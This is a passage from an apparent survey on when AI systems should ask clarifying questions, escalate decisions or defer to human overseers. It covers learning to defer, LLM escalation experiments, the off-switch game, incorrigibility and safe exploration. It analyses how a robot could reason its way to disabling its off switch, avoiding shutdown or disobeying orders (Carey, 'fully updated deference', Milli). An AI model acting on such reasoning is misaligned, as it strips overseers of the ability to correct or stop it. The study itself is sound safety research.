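| Added reward | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions | F1 of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
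| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus determines how often the model asks, and the information reward makes its questions more useful. Only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, roughly 60% of the model's clarifying questions would be about requests that were already clear. On NQ-Open, the set of search queries AmbigQA is drawn from, the model asked too rarely. It asked about only 9.4% of the queries, which Li and colleagues describe as conservative, but AmbigQA's annotators judged more than half of such queries ambiguous.

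In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate clarifier without ambiguity labels. The clarifier has 1.7 billion parameters, follows an agent's work and can ask the user questions. Its reward is the change in the average log-probability it assigns to each word or word fragment of the user's true goal. Staying silent earns 0 and a distracting question can earn less, so one reward teaches both when and what to ask. The reward also depends on the clarifier's own epistemic state, since a question earns little if the clarifier can already infer the goal. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards with generic ones.

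Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail customer service and tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success, giving both domains equal weight, rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The trained clarifier's modest gain amounts to about three more airline tasks and one or two more retail tasks per agent. Better questions might not have added much more. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18% when it was told the user's full goal at the start.

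### Readings the model doesn't know about

A model that has never heard of the 2016 film will confidently answer "Sterling Holloway". If the user meant the 2016 film, the answer is wrong and the user gets no warning. By the model's estimate, asking would gain nothing, but if 40% of users mean the newer film, asking could help many of them. Helping those users would therefore require an input-based target, set by world ambiguity, but the model can act only on model ambiguity.

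Kim and colleagues' experiment offers a partial answer. They scored APA against labels that ignore what the model knows, and it still did better than training directly on those labels. So on average, targets based on what the model knows also served users better, though that doesn't help the user who meant the film the model doesn't know.

Developers could help some of these users by distinguishing between recognizing a reading and being able to answer it. Suppose a model knows that the 2016 film exists but not who was in it, and that a wrong answer loses 1 point while "I don't know" scores 0. Answering "Holloway" is right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4, so it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If the model asks first, it can answer correctly 60% of the time and say "I don't know" otherwise, which averages 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 after the 0.1 penalty for asking. The model should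 therefore ask, even though M(x) contains only one answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer.

Other models may know of a film that the model being trained does not. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer each request and treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. If one model answers "Holloway" and another "Johansson", the target becomes a clarifying question, even for a model that knows only one of the films. A model trained this way might learn that film titles often have several versions, and ask which one the user means without knowing the options. However, models also disagree when some of them are wrong. If one answers that Galle identified Neptune and another answers that Herschel did, the user has nothing to clarify. CLAIM therefore uses a separate model to judge whether the request itself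 lacks information, and a further model to resolve any conflict between that judgment and the disagreement signal.

Developers can also give the model the missing knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all. Retrieved documents could supply some of the missing answers, but Su and Cardie's results suggest that models would need training to look for alternative readings in those documents.

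Finally, the model can state which reading it has assumed. Poelitz and colleagues tested something similar by showing 210 people recorded moves from their puzzle. When people couldn't see the board and got only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. Precise descriptions of the chosen piece helped them catch errors. When the researchers also added expressions of doubt to the moves they knew were wrong, people accepted only 36% of those moves but still accepted 74% of the correct ones. Expressions of doubt based on the model's own uncertainty were poorly targeted and could do more harm than good. But a model doesn't need to detect its own errors to describe its choice. The answer "Sterling Holloway, in the 1967 film" lets a user who meant the newer film notice the mistake, even if the model knows of no other version.

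## Deferring to humans

A system that defers hands the decision to a person, for example by passing a loan application to a bank employee instead of approving it. This differs from asking a clarifying question, where the model gets information from the user but still makes the decision. Whether deferring helps depends on how likely the system and the employee each are to be right.

### When to hand over a decision

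Suppose a wrong decision costs C, asking a human costs a, and a right decision costs nothing. The system is right with probability p and the human with probability h. The expected costs are:

- Act: (1 − p)C
- Ask: a + (1 − h)C

Asking is cheaper when a + (1 − h)C < (1 − p)C, which simplifies to:

p < h − a/C

With C = 100, a = 5 and h = 0.95, the system should ask whenever p is below 0.90. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 30 from acting and 10 from asking. If the only person available is right 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.55 and the expected loss from asking rises to 45, so the same system should act. Its knowledge of its own accuracy is the same in both cases. Even a perfectly calibrated system therefore needs information about the human to decide when to defer.

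The human's accuracy also varies from case to case. A loan officer may be excellent on mortgages and poor on farm loans. Writing p(x) and h(x) for the two probabilities on a particular case, the system should ask if:

h(x) − p(x) > a/C

Research on learning to defer, including papers by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, builds this comparison into training. The developer trains a classifier and its deferral rule together. The objective counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on, so the classifier can specialize in cases that the expert tends to get wrong. (The rule assumes that every error has a known, finite cost, which fails when a mistake is irreversible.)

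### How language models escalate

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on a simpler version of the rule, in which the human is always right and the threshold is 1 − a/C. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%.

The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved an application, whether crowd workers had labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. Most prompts included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. This let the researchers see how the models' escalation changed with the chance that their predictions were right.

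They summarized each model by the prediction accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For two models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even when the prediction was certain to be right. The prompts didn't specify how to weigh errors against escalations, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But a developer who replaces one model with another could unintentionally cause a drastic change in how often the system escalates.

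When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated, and found them too high in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because errors ranging from 38 points too low to 27 points too high cancelled out.

The next test used the 75% threshold. The table shows how often two models made the choice that the rule requires.

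| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

A model can't work out the threshold without the costs, so the useful comparison is between the second and fourth columns of figures. When the costs were stated, reasoning before the decision improved both models by 11 to 15 points.

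Supervised fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, computing the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The examples covered three of the four subjects and six cost ratios, from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, including on films, the subject left out of training.

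This training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate p. When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time, because a guess of around 80% is clearly on one side of nearly all the thresholds that the six cost ratios correspond to (50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%). At the 75% threshold, where the exact figure mattered, only 48–68% of choices were right. A developer would have to combine this training with one of the state estimators described earlier.

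The assumption that the human is always right is also wrong for some of these tasks. A hotel manager who reviews a booking doesn't know whether the guest will cancel. If the manager is right 80% of the time and the costs stay the same, the threshold should be 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, and a model trained to use 0.75 would escalate too often.

### Deferring partway through an answer

A model can also hand over before it has finished. In Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a small model passes hard tasks to a larger one, and h is the larger model's chance of being right. The system keeps a running estimate of whether the small model's answer will be correct. After each token, it updates the log-odds of success:

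log-odds after t tokens = starting log-odds + λ(e₁) + … + λ(eₜ)

Here e is a signal, such as the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, and λ converts it into evidence for or against success. Developers fit λ to earlier answers they have graded, because raw entropy isn't a probability of being right.

At the end of the answer, the threshold is h − a/C, as before. Earlier on, handing over also saves the cost of the remaining tokens. With T tokens in total and a cost of κ per token, comparing "hand over now" with "finish the answer" gives a threshold of:

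h − a/C + (T − t)κ/C

This comparison leaves out a third option, continuing for a few tokens and then deciding with more evidence. In a simulation with h = 0.9 and a/C = 0.15, the formula gave a threshold of 0.83 after the first token. The small model's average chance of success was 0.60, so the system deferred on 62% of tasks immediately. The optimal policy kept its threshold below 0.1 until the last token, when it rose to 0.75. This policy was more accurate (96.0% instead of 93.4%) and had a lower total loss.

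Shaikh then tried a simpler version, with one constant threshold, on 257 Python programming tasks. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of them alone, and the larger one, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. The pair solved 74.7%, with the larger model taking over on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Together they generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, though each token from the larger model takes more compute.

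The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. Its h was therefore 0.56 on those tasks, compared with 0.81 on average, so a system that uses the average will overestimate the benefit of deferring. The small model was also sometimes confidently wrong, and no threshold can catch an error that produces the same signals as a correct answer.

Longer reasoning may make this worse. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) argue in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* that a model that keeps reasoning after it has settled on an action can become overconfident in a poor choice and stop deferring. Their system uses a probe to detect when the model has settled, ends the reasoning there, and then measures uncertainty. This is compatible with the benefit DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found, because their models reasoned about how bad a mistake would be after making a prediction.

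### Why predicting failure is not enough

Many systems ask for help whenever the predicted risk of failure is high. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *Calibration Is Not Control* that two situations can have the same risk but call for different actions. Suppose an agent has an 82% chance of failing in each of two tasks. In one, an expert could still complete the task, but in the other the agent has already made success impossible, so calling the expert would only waste effort.

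To measure how much this matters, the researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent's attempt up to a chosen point, then tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Handing over was best in 46% of situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, and quitting was best in 48%. Situations of both kinds were mixed together across the whole range of scores.

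Better calibration can't separate them, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. In one test, recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions based on that score.

Changing the training labels helped. Zhang and colleagues trained one predictor on whether the agent would fail and another on how well a handover would turn out, keeping the input features, the type of predictor and the method of choosing thresholds the same. The average loss compared with the best option was 0.513 with the failure labels and 0.094 with the handover labels. They also tested two controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. The controller trained on the outcomes of each option handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The one triggered by predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. When every task was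 handed over, 40% succeeded.

These results come mainly from one simulated environment. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where "intervening" meant having the model check its own answer. The labels also require trying several options from the same point, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible with a real loan applicant.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns when to ask for support as cases arrive. It scores how likely support is to improve the agent's output, and asks whenever the score exceeds a threshold. It also asks in a small random share of the remaining cases, because otherwise it would never learn when it was wrong not to ask. It uses the results to adjust the threshold until the agent misses no more than a chosen share of the cases where support would have helped. In four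 applications, including medical diagnosis and household planning, the system asked far less often than an agent that decided for itself when to ask, and missed a similar or smaller share of those cases.

For tasks with a checkable answer, this method counts support as helpful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. It doesn't subtract the cases where support does the reverse. The benefit of asking depends on both:

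h − p = P(only the human is right) − P(only the system is right)

If a system is right 70% of the time, a reviewer is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the reviewer would correct 18% of decisions and change 28% from right to wrong. Counting only the corrections is reasonable for a reliable expert, but here it would hide the fact that the reviewer makes decisions worse overall.

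### The off-switch game

A system may be unsure what the human wants, as well as whether its own decision is correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about what the human wants can give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal normally has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

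The robot in the game tries to maximize the value of the outcome to the human, but doesn't know how much the human values its plan. It has three options:

- Act: carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer: propose the plan and wait. The human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The expected values are:

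- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human will allow the plan only if it is good. This holds only if the human's choice carries information about the plan. If something random, such as a lightning strike, pressed the switch, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes surer that its plan is good. The last column of the table is for a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

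| Probability that the plan is good | Act | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With an infallible human, deferring is never worse than acting alone, but it has no advantage when the robot is certain. With the fallible human, the robot does better by acting alone once it is more than about 97% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that acting alone is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

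They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value U, and π′ is its slope, then:

advantage of deferring = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the human overrides the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the plan's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the overrides were random.

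Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't pick a useful plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game and also finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

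### A robot that is uncertain about the wrong things

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty doesn't help if the robot's model of the human's goals contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a plan is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, a safe alternative is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot believe the plan is worth either 2 or 54.

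The faulty robot is uncertain, as the theory requires. But in both cases it considers, the plan looks better than the alternative or shutting down, so a command to shut down can't change its decision. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and the plan is harmful, the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall, whatever commands they give.

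Carey compares this with a robot that engineers have hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The human can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it does something else, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This requires only that one small part of the system works, not that the whole model of human goals is correct. But it fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the human can shut it down. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward makes even a sound robot seek shutdown, and a reward that only makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down fails if avoiding the shutdown button brings even a small benefit.

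*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether robots should be willing to disobey humans. In 2017, Milli and colleagues argued that this willingness can be useful, since people give mistaken orders and a robot with an accurate model of what they want can serve them better by disobeying. They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that a robot with a safeguard against some kinds of mistake is still unresponsive to correction when it has others. An off switch is most useful when the designers have overlooked something, so it shouldn't work only for mistakes they anticipated.

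### A robot that can learn without deferring

A second objection is "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which directed it at the research group of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot defers because the human has information it lacks. If it can get that information by observing people, then once it has learned enough, it has no reason to defer. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can learn first and then act.

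In the example above, deferring to the human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.3. The robot would get 6 if it could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan is good and then decide. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They acknowledge this limitation and note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then choose.

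Giving the robot uncertainty it can never resolve doesn't help. The robot can learn what people want from any behavior that reveals it, so its uncertainty is permanent only if nothing they do reveals it. In that case, their use of the off switch doesn't reveal it either, and the robot may as well act on its average estimate.

The reply that a robot no longer needs correcting once it has learned what people want holds only if the possibilities it started with include the truth. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. It has a reason to listen to people until it knows the color, but nothing they tell it about color will stop it from making paperclips. To avoid this, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which Carey considers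 computationally intractable.

The objection is weaker for systems that can't yet learn people's wishes reliably without asking, because deferring may be the best way for them to find out. But this reason to defer would weaken as the systems became more capable.

### Deference that does not depend on confidence

Developers can instead train a system to accept correction however sure it is. Anthropic takes this approach with its Claude models, which it trains using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". This priority generally takes precedence over Claude's other ethical principles when they conflict.

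The stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. The same flaw could distort its estimate of p. A model with bad values may be certain that its plan is good, and a rule to defer only when uncertain would then fail in the cases that matter most.

A numerical example shows why a developer might want deference from a confident model. Suppose 5% of models have flawed values, people try to stop a flawed model in half of the situations they review, and they mistakenly try to stop a sound one in 1%. When someone tries to stop a model, the probability that it is flawed is:

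(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

If sound and flawed models are equally confident, their confidence doesn't change this figure. A sound model could do the calculation and decide to stop, but a flawed one might get it wrong, so the developer has a reason to train both to stop without relying on their own calculations.

A model can accept correction without having to ask permission. The constitution rules out blind obedience, including to Anthropic, and describes oversight as a minimal check, such as a legitimate instruction to stop an action. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution but speaks for himself in the talk, says Claude shouldn't undermine decisions such as shutting it down, withdrawing it from use or training a new model. A model can follow this principle and still use the threshold h − a/C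 to decide when to escalate a loan application.

"Stop when a legitimate overseer tells you to" is close to an input-based target, so the developer doesn't need to measure p. The model still has to judge whether the instruction is legitimate, and it could be wrong.

This approach leads to worse outcomes when the model is right and the overseer is wrong. Anthropic accepts this for now because people can't yet verify which models deserve more trust. Unlike Carey's hard-coded shutdown, the approach relies on training to make the model accept correction, and the constitution warns that training may not produce the intended behavior. A developer who uses this approach therefore still needs an off switch that works without the model's cooperation.

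## Exploring safely by asking for help

To weigh the risk of acting against the drawbacks of deferring, a system must know roughly how bad a mistake would be. An agent exploring an unfamiliar place often doesn't know this, and some mistakes are permanent. For example, a delivery robot that tests a steep ramp by driving onto it may tip over and never be able to apply what it learned.

### Why trial and error fails

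*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It can't safely try either action, but avoiding both means giving up the chance of permanent high reward.

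Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake. Some analyses return the agent to a starting point after each attempt, and others assume it can always get back to any situation. A less obvious version of this assumption is to judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent that picked the wrong action then counts as successful, because it could do no better from there.

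Under these assumptions, a learner can make any number of mistakes as long as its average loss per step shrinks toward zero. That standard is too weak if a single mistake can end everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of getting through each step safely. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, then:

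P(no catastrophe in T steps) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

To avoid such mistakes, the agent needs a reason for caution before anything has gone wrong, and novelty provides one. Novelty depends on the agent's history as well as on the situation. A wet ramp is new to a robot that has only worked indoors but routine for one that has worked outside all winter, even if their cameras show the same image. Whether to drive on or ask for help is therefore a state-dependent target. Novelty is a more natural trigger than low confidence, because a confidence estimate fitted to past cases is least reliable in situations unlike those cases.

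### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a type of learner that must either be accurate or admit ignorance. They call the framework KWIK, after the paper's title. The learner starts with a set H of possible rules, one of which is true, and receives inputs in any order, including the least helpful one. For each input, it has two options:

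- Predict the output, which must be within ε of the true value.
- Say "I don't know", and then observe the output, possibly with some noise.

A run fails if the learner makes even one inaccurate prediction, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. This is stricter than the confidence thresholds described earlier, which accept some wrong answers. The learner may say "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times, however long the run lasts, which rules out a learner that always declines to predict.

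In one of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights among a group of regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know which customers these are. With ten customers there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and the learner keeps a list of those that fit everything it has observed. If all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes what happens and crosses off every pair that implied the wrong result.

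When all ten customers are in the bar, the learner can predict peace on the first night, because the peacemaker must be among them. Each time it says "I don't know", it can then eliminate at least one pair, so it can say this at most 89 times. In general the bound is |H| − 1. A learner that memorized the result for each group of customers might need to say "I don't know" 1,024 times, once for every possible group.

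Noise raises the bound on the number of times the learner admits it doesn't know. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the learner needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips, and it admits it doesn't know on each of them. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, that is 185 admissions.

KWIK learners are useful for exploration because they identify what an agent doesn't yet know. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses among three routes with total costs of 12, 13 and 14. The cost of each segment of a route is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It first takes the middle route and learns that a segment with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1.

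Ordinary regression might fit these results with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and estimate the route costs as 14, 13 and 14, so the agent would always take the middle route. A KWIK learner predicts a cost only when all the weights that fit the data give the same answer. A segment with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, which determines the cost of the worst route. But no combination of past observations gives the cost of [0, 0, 1], which appears on the best route, so the learner outputs "I don't know". The agent provisionally treats the unknown cost as zero, tries that route and finds that it has the lowest cost. With d features, the agent takes a wrong route at most d times.

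This agent is optimistic about what it doesn't know, as is Rmax, an exploration algorithm that encourages the agent to visit states it knows little about. That works well if the worst outcome is a slow trip. If the unknown segment might be a cliff, the agent needs the same warning that it doesn't know the segment, but it should respond by asking someone.

A learner that must never be wrong can also have to admit that it doesn't know a great many times. Take a rule that holds only when certain of n yes-or-no conditions are all true. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "false" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most n + 1 times. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) admissions. For 40 conditions, that is about a million admissions, compared with at most 41 mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners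 that may make a few mistakes in exchange for fewer admissions.

The accuracy guarantee also requires H to contain the true rule. If the bar has two instigators, all the remaining pairs may agree on a wrong prediction, and the learner will make it without asking for help. Li and colleagues leave the case where H lacks the true rule as an open problem.

### Measuring distance from past experience

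*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* replaces the list of rules with a measure of distance. The agent sees its current state as n numbers and can ask a mentor to show what they would do there. The agent never observes rewards or near misses, so it learns only from the mentor's choices.

Asking helps in the long run only if the agent can apply an answer to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar state is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and m(s) for the mentor's action in that state. For some constant λ and all states s and s′:

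|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ λ × distance(s, s′)

Their example is that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a description based on size alone would violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts the mentor's action, with a test of familiarity:

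1. The ordinary learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states where it asked for help, and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is more than ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the list.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It still asks at random now and then, so that the ordinary learner keeps improving.

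Suppose the mentor has told the delivery robot to drive up a 5° ramp and to stop at a 12° one, and ε is 1°. At 5.5°, the learner proposes driving, and the robot drives. At 11.8°, the learner wrongly proposes driving again. The robot has seen a very similar ramp, at 12°, but the closest ramp it was told to drive up is 6.8° shallower, so it asks for help. The test therefore measures how familiar the proposed action is in that situation, not just how familiar the situation is.

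When the agent acts alone and chooses differently than the mentor would have, the test limits the added risk to at most λε, because the mentor chose the same action for an input within ε of the current one. The total added risk is therefore at most λε times the number of wrong proposals. The designer can bring this total toward zero by choosing a smaller ε for a longer run, but the agent then has to ask for help more often.

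The main theorem guarantees that, as the number of steps T grows, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The mentor and the agent are compared along separate paths from the same starting point, so an agent that gets permanently stuck can't count as successful. The proof derives the reward guarantee from a safety guarantee. Because the agent never sees rewards, its guarantee against catastrophe has to hold for every suitable definition of catastrophe at once. That guarantee keeps the agent close enough to the mentor's path to earn similar rewards.

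The number of requests grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only slightly slower than T if n is large. Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the agent would ask for help on 3% of steps if one number describes the state (n = 1), and on 53% if ten do. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of requests, since the mentor wouldn't have to cover the whole space one request at a time.

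The guarantees also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe and local generalization holds.

### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

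An agent can also judge novelty without a measure of distance, by using its beliefs about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of its environment. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

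For example, suppose an agent has four models with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar action earns 0.8 in all of them. A new action earns 0 in the third model and 1 in the others, so its average is higher, at 0.93. If β is 0.95, the agent considers the first three models. The new action's worst case is then 0, so the agent chooses the familiar one. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and tries the new action.

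Such an agent would rarely discover anything by itself, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor. To decide when, it samples a plausible model of the world and a plausible model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It hands over control if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

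Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to favor the first.

The paper's safety theorem covers events that have never happened before and can be recognized within a chosen limit on computation. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause such an event also approaches 1, though the mentor still might be. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. For any such event, one of the agent's models matches the true world until the event occurs, then gives zero reward forever. Past experience can't rule this model out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking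 it into account.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious while maximizing its ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow rewards as low as −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could lose it much more than it could gain. The agent predicts the value of its best plan as a weighted average of future rewards, and it hands control to a mentor whenever that value is −1 or lower.

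As a simplified case, take L = 99 and an agent that expects a reward of 1 at every step unless disaster strikes. If disaster has probability p and would mean −99 forever, the predicted value is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

| Chance of disaster under the best plan | Predicted value | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Agent |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | Agent |
| 1% | 0 | Agent |
| 2% | −1 | Mentor |
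| 5% | −4 | Mentor |

The agent hands over to the mentor when even its best plan has a chance of disaster above 2/(L + 1), so raising L to 999 would lower this threshold to 0.2%. If it has a safe alternative, the agent is cautious at much lower risks. With the original L, it will give up a familiar plan worth 0.9 for a new one that yields 1 if it succeeds only if the new plan's chance of disaster is below 0.1%.

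The probability p comes from the agent's prior, which covers every environment a program can simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs reproduce the agent's whole history and then switch to −L the first time a particular thing happens, such as the robot leaving the building. The easier that moment is to specify, the more weight such programs get. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that could read the history and stop at exactly the current point. A short program means something simple to describe is happening for the first time. Each time the event happens without harm, the warning weakens, because specifying "the fifth time" takes a longer program than specifying "the first time".

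Under the safety theorem, if L is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor has. This also applies to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn reward. If a hack is simple to describe and no mentor would use it, the agent won't use it either. The theorem improves on Cohen and Hutter's, whose bound also depends on how complex the environment is.

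However, each extra bit in the shortest description of an event doubles the L required. An event that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as 12 characters of text, needs an L of roughly 10³⁰ times an unknown constant, so the L of 99 in the example would guarantee almost nothing.

The capability theorem states that the agent's prospects are about as good as its best mentor's, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. To learn what the mentors can do, the agent also hands over to a mentor at random, with a probability that falls over time. The number of handovers for safety is limited, however long the agent runs. But this limit is proportional to L, so the values of L that give strong safety guarantees allow an enormous number of handovers.

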